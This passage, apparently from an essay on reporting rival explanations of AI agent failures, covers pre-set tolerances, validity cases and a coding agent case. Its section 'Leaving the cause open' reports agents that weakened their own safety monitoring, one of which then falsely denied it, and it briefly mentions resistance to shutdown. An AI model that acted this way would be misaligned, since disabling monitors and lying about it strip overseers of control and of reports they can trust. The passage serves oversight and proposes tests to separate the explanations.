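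The overseer should choose the features, the model class and the tolerance before fitting any models, and date that part of the report. Otherwise, readers can't rule out that someone adjusted these choices to exclude an unwelcome rule. If a later discovery justifies a change, the report can give both versions.

Many members of a large Rashomon set are near-copies of each other, so the overseer should group the rival explanations by the features they use and describe one from each group. The overseer should also state whether the search listed the whole set or only produced a number of refits.

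A report should include every test, whatever the result. If the 40 new repairs counted against all four rules, a report that left them out would be worse than one written before the test.

Developers are most likely to resist the last entry because it asks them to state an interest, but it is the only entry that helps a reader judge the risk of selection. A developer may have good reasons to prefer the "long" rule. For example, its engineers may have watched the agent lose track of its task during long edits, and stating this lets others check it.

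A report also has to include the conditions under which it stops being valid. Mukundan and colleagues suggest a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution states its claim, the evidence for it, the limits on its use, and what will happen if the evidence fails, such as a narrower use or a review of decisions already made. The coding agent should get a new report after an update to its model or harness, or after a month in which disputed repairs make up more than, say, a tenth of its work.

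An overseer can reasonably report one explanation when tests have ruled out the others, or when nearly all defensible analyses agree, as Mahale's criterion for explanations of a network would require. The report should then name the rival explanations that failed and the tests they failed.

### Leaving the cause open

Developers sometimes admit that they don't know why an agent misbehaved. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI had disclosed. In each, an agent treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

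OpenAI offered the benign explanation, over-persistence, only as a possibility, which left room for others, such as a tendency to avoid being watched. The company had an obvious reason to prefer the benign explanation and could easily have presented it as the finding. As with resistance to shutdown, clearer instructions might be enough to fix over-persistence but not a tendency to evade monitoring.

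A report that leaves the cause open is most useful when it includes a way to narrow it down. Here, a developer could run the agent on some tasks where the monitoring gets in the way and others where the monitoring is present but doesn't. An over-persistent agent should interfere with the monitoring mainly in the first kind of task, and should remove other obstacles just as readily. An agent that avoids being watched should interfere in both kinds. In the meantime, the developer can put the monitoring where the agent has no permission to change it, which is sensible under either explanation.

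### Confused readers and excuses for inaction

One objection to reporting several explanations is that readers can't use them, and there is some evidence for this. Several participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues felt overwhelmed by how much they had to verify, even with a display the researchers had designed to help them. A manager who receives 1,000 decision trees will probably read the first one and ignore the rest, and so will still rely on a single explanation, now chosen arbitrarily instead of deliberately.

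This is a good reason to keep the report short, but a weak reason to leave out the rival explanations. The software company's managers need to know that large repairs tend to fail, that nobody yet knows whether length or the number of files is responsible, what to do for now, and when the test results will arrive, all of which fits in four sentences. The full table can follow for the engineers and the auditor. A rejected loan applicant may need even less, perhaps only the reasons that all the good explanations share and a note that other reasons are in dispute.

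It is unclear how much readers would gain from seeing several explanations, because none of the three studies of people described here compared a report that gave one explanation with a report that gave several. The display that listed an agent's assumptions raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy, so a list of rival explanations might also make a report look more thorough without improving anyone's decisions. An organization could test this by giving some managers one version of the report and other managers the other, then asking them all to predict how the agent will do on the disputed repairs.

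The other objection is that uncertainty gives developers an excuse to do nothing. A developer could say that it can't fix the agent until it knows the cause, and then never run the test. This is a real risk, especially if the report only lists rival explanations. The report should also include an action that makes sense under all of them, a date for the test, and the name of the person responsible. Capping and splitting repairs is such an action, so the company can do it now, before the cause is settled.

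A developer could also create doubt on purpose by accepting rival explanations that barely fit. With a tolerance of 22.5 percentage points instead of 8, the Rashomon set for the 400-run record would include the rule that every repair succeeds. The developer could then say that, according to some of the models, there is no pattern to explain. This is another reason to set the tolerance in advance and to base it on the number of runs, not on how much doubt the developer wants.

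A developer can also use a single explanation to justify inaction. If it wants to avoid an expensive repair, it can report only the explanation that makes the failures someone else's responsibility, and readers who see no other explanation have no grounds to object.
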